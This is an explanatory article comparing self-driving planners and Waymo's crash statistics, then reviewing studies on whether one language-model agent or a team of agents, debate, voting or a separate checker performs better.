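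*EMMA* (2024), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, went further towards a single model. Waymo trained a version of Gemini to output a car's future positions from camera images, the car's recent movements and an instruction such as a turn. EMMA's planned paths beat earlier methods on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's researchers reported that EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing power for everyday use.

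### Letting the planner drive

EMMA's result on nuScenes comes from an open-loop test, which compares a planned path with the one a human driver took, without letting the planner drive. If a planner drifts 20 centimetres too far left every second, its error in this test never exceeds 60 centimetres, because each three-second plan starts from the human's position. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as planned and then gives the planner the new scene, so the same drift would take the car two metres off course after ten seconds, possibly into another lane.

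The difference became prominent in 2023 through nuPlan, a set of simulated drives based on real ones. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reported that a planner with handwritten rules did very well in nuPlan's closed-loop test, while planners trained to imitate human paths did poorly. There was even a partial trade-off between doing well in the open-loop test and driving well in the closed-loop one.

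Some of the test conditions helped rule-based planners. They received the true positions of all objects and a detailed map, so they did not have to handle perception errors. PDM-Closed, the 2023 planner, also chose between possible paths with a formula that closely resembled nuPlan's own score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, adds that the simulated traffic followed a rule much like the best simple planner's, which may have given such planners an unfair advantage.

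Learned planners have since improved. The table shows closed-loop scores that Look (2026) collected in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. The scores are out of 100, and the traffic in these tests reacts to the car.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best planner on nuPlan | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
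| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 90.6 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

Adding rules to Diffusion Planner raised its score by about 10 points on the ordinary scenarios and 13 on the hard ones, which is good evidence for combining rules with learning. Without rules, CaRL came close to PDM-Closed, which suggests that imitating recorded drivers may be a bigger weakness than learning itself. PDM-Closed's low score on the hard scenarios is less informative, because researchers selected those scenarios for being hard for that planner.

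### Sixteen planners with the same perception

Look also tested rule-based planners with the imperfect perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model. He kept UniAD's weights fixed and replaced only its planner. He ran the tests in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera images from recorded drives and inserts extra cars. The 16 replacement planners combined four standard ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing how to follow it. They received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road areas, but no detailed map.

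HUGSIM's score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort along the way. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. Of the 16 replacements, nine scored higher and seven lower. The best, which searches for a path the car can physically follow and then optimises its movements, scored 41.8. The second best scored 41.0, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to one planner's luck.

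| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering towards the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

In one scenario, UniAD detected a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its planner drove on and hit it after four seconds. The best replacement planner went around it. When a car steered towards the test car, UniAD's forecasts did not predict the turn, and a planner that relied on those forecasts had no advantage.

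UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the replacement planner finished the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner must have been at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could be the cause. As with the captioning system, this test was possible only because people and other programs can read what the earlier parts produce.

This experiment compares planners rather than whole designs. UniAD also dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of the best replacement. WA-JEPA did better on the easy and medium scenarios, but the replacement did better on the hard ones. HUGSIM also ignores the direction of traffic, so a planner can swerve into the oncoming lane without penalty. That may inflate the gain with standing cars, since Look found that planners of this kind lost points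 on nuPlan for cutting corners through the oncoming lane.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. When the test on nuScenes used the car's exact outline, one of Look's planners collided in 0.14% of cases and UniAD's in 0.53%. With a coarser outline, the rates were 0.75% and 0.28%. Most of the Look planner's extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarse test put its outline in the wrong place.

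### Waymo's mixed design

Waymo's commercial cars combine end-to-end training with readable interfaces. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one part that combines data from cameras, laser scanners and radar, and another, trained with Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. For example, the second part can signal that the car should take another route around a burning vehicle, even if the lanes beside it are clear. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

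These parts exchange dense arrays and can all be trained together. They also output objects and road features in a readable form, which Waymo uses to check paths, run simulations and evaluate the driving. A separate layer in the car checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, became "modular spaghetti" that it could not maintain at scale, so it moved to fewer, larger models. But Waymo considers a pure end-to-end model too hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot try again as a chatbot can.

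The checking layer is the best argument for keeping some separation, because a rule about braking distance applies to any path, however the model produced it. Waymo calls the layer independent, but wrote in 2025 that the main decoder also generates signals for checking paths. If the layer relies on these signals, it could also miss objects that the main model misses. The best argument for end-to-end training is that engineers don't have to decide in advance what information each part should pass to the next. Waymo has not published a comparison of its design with either alternative, so these are an experienced company's judgements rather than measurements.

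### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without them, the reduction would be about 74%.

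*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the US road-safety institute IIHS, also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS cautions that the federal system for collecting such data needs improvement.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but it does not show why. It does not compare Waymo's driving software with another design. The cars also have laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, and Waymo changed the software over the years in which they drove these miles. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers had 6.71 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

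Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides after several of its cars entered a construction closure. An outdated map, a missed barrier or a bad plan could cause such a failure in either a pipeline or a single model, so Waymo's failures also do not show which design is more reliable. The 82% figure is a poor measure of this risk because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

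To isolate the effect of design, a company would need two fleets with the same sensors, maps and routes but different software designs. If the fleets have $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ injury crashes per million miles, the number of million miles each must drive is roughly

$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

If one fleet had Waymo's present crash rate of 0.67 and the other had half that rate, each would have to drive about 70 million miles to show the difference. Detecting a reduction of one fifth would take about 530 million miles per fleet, nearly twice as many as Waymo's cars had driven in total. Both figures again assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

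## One language-model agent or several

Since 2025, researchers have run many comparisons to find out whether one language model should carry out a whole task or several should share it. They run both agent designs on the same tasks, and the only cost is the computing.

### What agents pass to one another

Suppose the property website needs a written report on a home. In the simplest design, one model uses a few tools in a loop. It searches the sales records, reads the results, reads the surveyor's report, and continues until it can write its own. Everything it has read stays in its context, the text it receives before each step.

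A programmer can instead split the work into a fixed sequence of calls, where the first extracts facts from the survey, the next estimates a price and the last writes the report. A coordinator can also decide during the task what to delegate. It sends instructions to workers, which are often the same model with different prompts, and combines their replies. Independent agents each attempt the whole task, and a program combines their answers, for example by a vote. In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own.

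When one agent passes on only a summary of what it has read, details can disappear. A worker that reads 60 pages of survey might report "slight damp in the cellar" without mentioning that the damp is next to the fuse box, and the agent writing the report has no reason to ask. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this loss mathematically. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message written from that context, then

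$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full context could always write the message itself and carry on from there, so it can do at least as well as an ideal reader of the message. But real models overlook things in long contexts, and workers may use their tools to find facts that a single agent would never have looked up.

A program can also fail to parse a message it receives. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first list a set number of agents in a particular format. With a small Qwen model, formatting errors accounted for 57% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems. Larger models probably make fewer such errors, but they can occur at every interface added.

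### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues published a widely used classification of these failures in 2025. Three people separately labelled 15 transcripts of multi-agent runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which labellers agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

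If chance agreement were 50%, for example, a kappa of 0.88 would mean agreement on 94% of cases. The labels are therefore fairly clear, but 15 transcripts are too few to show how common each failure is.

The classification has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Some come from the design of the system, such as when an agent disobeys the task's specification. Others arise between agents, such as when one ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification. The rest are failures to check the work. A single agent can also disobey a specification or skip a check, so finding these failures in a team does not prove that dividing the work caused them.

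*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in forecasting. In a design with a fixed sequence of stages, the later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another design, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures among agents that keep private memories, such as when one agent delegates part of a task and then does not use the result.

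### Five designs on six sets of tasks

To learn whether dividing the work helps, researchers have to run a single agent on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using the same prompts and tools for every design. It covers 260 combinations of model, design and task set. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

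| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 | – |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| All tasks | 47 | 37 | 46 | 48 |

A fifth design, a coordinator whose workers could also message one another, averaged 45%. Overall, communication among agents made almost no difference, but a coordinator raised the score by 28 points on financial analysis and lowered it by 29 on crafting. The independent agents did worst, but a program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so their score is not evidence against voting.

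Kim and colleagues' settings cast doubt on their claim that the computing budgets were equal. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task, while a coordinator's three workers could take 45 in total, with three steps each in each of five rounds. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the coordinator design averaged 27.7. The losses on crafting therefore occurred despite the extra work, and some of the gain on financial analysis may have come from it.

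The study also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate and 4.4 for a coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. These are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work the agents' errors caused, not counts of failed tasks. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, so independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often. Error amplification by itself had no significant effect on success.

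Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns $T$ to the number of agents $n$:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

Going from three agents to six nearly triples the turns by this formula, although six is an extrapolation from smaller teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in web development and found that use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. Total use continued to rise beyond that, so a team of eight does not use the fewest tokens overall.

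### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Transcripts from the same study suggest why the results for finance and crafting differ so much. To research a merger, one worker can read the regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. None needs the others' results until the coordinator combines them. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and in the study it covered less ground.

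A single agent crafted a stone wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. When a team did the same task, its coordinator assigned the recipe to one worker, had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Only the third worker did anything necessary. When each step needs the result of the one before, extra workers cannot save time, and information can be lost in every message between them.

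Even a strictly sequential task can be worth dividing if it is long. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh the loss at each handover against the difficulty of working with an ever longer context. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The chance that a step succeeds with $c$ tokens in the context is

$$e^{-(0.002 + 0.000005\,c)}$$

The task description takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. A single agent keeps all of this. In the divided system, a new agent takes over after every five transactions and receives only the description and a 300-token note. The table shows the chance of finishing without an error if each handover has a 2% or a 10% chance of ruining the task.

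| Transactions | One agent | New agents, 2% risk | New agents, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 78% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 55% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 19% |

These values are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also tested the idea on a real ledger task. They measured how one model's accuracy fell as its context grew and how much was lost at each handover, and predicted that several agents would do better than one on tasks longer than 10 steps. They did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. The tests included nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at 10 remains untested.

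Anchan and Sen also cite a team that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of a million moves without an error by giving each move to a fresh agent and taking votes. This design suits the puzzle because a short message can describe the position of every disc, but the state of most tasks is harder to pass on.

How a team of agents divides the work also matters. In a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, summarised by Anchan and Sen, a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a long context. Six frameworks that automatically design the division failed on that task. On most other tasks, they did worse than a vote among several answers from one model, and the vote often cost less than a tenth as much.

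### More agents or more attempts

A vote among sampled answers is a much harder test for a team of agents than a single attempt, because the vote also uses extra computing. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies on this basis. Several agents had beaten a single attempt in 123 paired comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage vanished or reversed when the agents were compared with a set of sampled answers. The multi-agent systems were 4.2 points worse on average than baselines that used sampled answers or a matched budget.

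In one of the nine studies, Choi and colleagues separated the effect of debate from the effect of making several attempts. Across 14 pairs of model and test, a single attempt averaged 67.0%. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a vote on five answers given before any debate reached 74.7%, about three points higher, with less computing.

The extra cost is easy to underestimate. Suppose $K$ agents answer in $T$ rounds, and from the second round on each reads the other agents' previous answers. If an answer makes up a share $r$ of the tokens in one ordinary call, the debate uses as many tokens as

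$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

separate attempts. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, that is 20 attempts. A fair opponent for this debate would therefore be a vote of 20, not of five.

Tran and Kiela gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens, testing four models on questions that require several facts in turn. At 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0%, agents in a debate 38.0% and agents working in a fixed sequence 37.6%. At 100 tokens, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the debate 37.0%. The 100-token budget allowed almost no useful reasoning and did not count final answers, so several agents may have been able to write more. At every larger budget, the single agent was best or statistically level with the best.

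Equal-budget tests disagree on whether debate beats voting, though the differences are small. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich et al., 2026) reports that debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and that mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines several agents' answers into one, beat voting by 2.7. Some of its tests used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points worse than voting. Wunderlich and colleagues also found that voting stopped improving earlier as the budget grew, so the better method may depend on how much a team is willing to spend.

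Agents given the same prompt have no private evidence to share, so discussion can only help them use what they already have. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (2026) found that agents working in parallel often produced overlapping ideas, while a single agent could see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them. Discussion should be more useful when each agent has different evidence, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that agents debating under these conditions still scored below chance on four-option questions.

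### Stronger models and the 45% rule

As models improve, discussion has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Let $a$ be the chance that a round of discussion turns a wrong agent right, and $b$ the chance that it turns a right agent wrong. If a share $p$ of the agents are right beforehand, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the share changes by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

which is negative once $p$ exceeds $a/(a+b)$. With $a$ at 20% and $b$ at 10%, the limit is 67%. A group that is right 50% of the time gains five points in a round, and one that is right 80% of the time loses four. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay fixed, whereas a better model might also be better at recognising a good argument.

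Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data. Adding agents tends to help when a single agent's success rate is below about 45%, and to do harm when it is above that. This rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 further comparisons, but each comparison used only 20 tasks. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant once the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same task set. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The study's averages include exceptions. For example, debate helped with office work, where a single agent completed 63% of tasks, and a coordinator did harm with command-line work, where a single agent completed 34%.

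The rule held for three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 completed 45% of the tasks alone and 48% with the best multi-agent design. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Choosing the best of four designs after the test exaggerates these gains somewhat, but the two models that scored lower alone clearly gained more.

The rule did worse in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, registered their plan in advance and compared one agent with a team of three in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, a worker that used the database and an adviser on company policy. Its task completion rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit,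 the team did 13 and 22 points worse. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team was not very good, because the coordinator planned without seeing descriptions of the database tools and the worker followed only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders to change data exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. The result also depended on which model simulated the customer. With a different model, the team gained 10 points in a case near the 45% threshold where it had previously tied. A better team might do better, but the experiment shows that a handover can easily cancel the benefit of specialisation.

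Teams may still help weaker models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a team of models with 8 billion weights matched a single model with 32 billion on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. This required the coordinator to reason before delegating, and the results were mixed when it did not.

Most of these studies suggest that the advantage of dividing the work has shrunk or reversed for strong models on tasks that fit comfortably into one context. Long contexts can be an exception, as GPT-5 did much better when an expert decided how to divide the work. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may handle long contexts and handovers better.

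### A separate checker

A checker has a simpler job than most agents in a team. It accepts or rejects a proposed answer or action, so engineers can replace it without changing the agent it checks. They can also measure its value directly, by switching it off or counting the errors it misses and the correct work it rejects.

Checking seems to reduce errors when agents share their work. Kim and colleagues found 22.7% fewer factual errors on average in designs where a coordinator or other agents checked the work, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. Independent agents without such checks made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. But the coordinator design completed no more tasks overall than one agent, probably because the extra work of coordination offset the benefit. Adding a checker to a single agent avoids much of that overhead.

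The best place for a checker is just before an action that is hard to undo. Yang and Shi cite an analysis of customer-service agents in which each mistaken change to the data cut the odds of success by more than 90%, while mistakes in reading data had little effect. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, a 90% cut would reduce the odds from 4 to 1 to 0.4 to 1, which is a 29% chance.

Yang and Shi also cite an experiment in which Kang and colleagues used checkers to compare an agent's actions with its conversation with the customer. The checkers raised the share of airline tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. Yang and Shi's own policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes. It could not veto an order and gave advice only when the coordinator asked. They designed a version with a veto but did not evaluate it.

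A checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the worker. Anchan and Sen model this by reducing the share of errors the checker catches from $q$ to

$$q\,(1 - \rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the dependence between the two, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. A checker that catches 80% of errors when it is independent would catch 40% at a dependence of 0.5 and 8% at 0.9. The formula is an assumption, not a measurement, but since language models often fail alike, a team should test the checker on mistakes its own worker has made, because errors from another source may be easier to catch.

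As with repeated checks, a different kind of checker should help, such as a program that looks up whether a booking exists. The checker also needs the original evidence. If it receives only the note about slight damp in the cellar, it cannot detect that the worker left out the fuse box, however capable it is.
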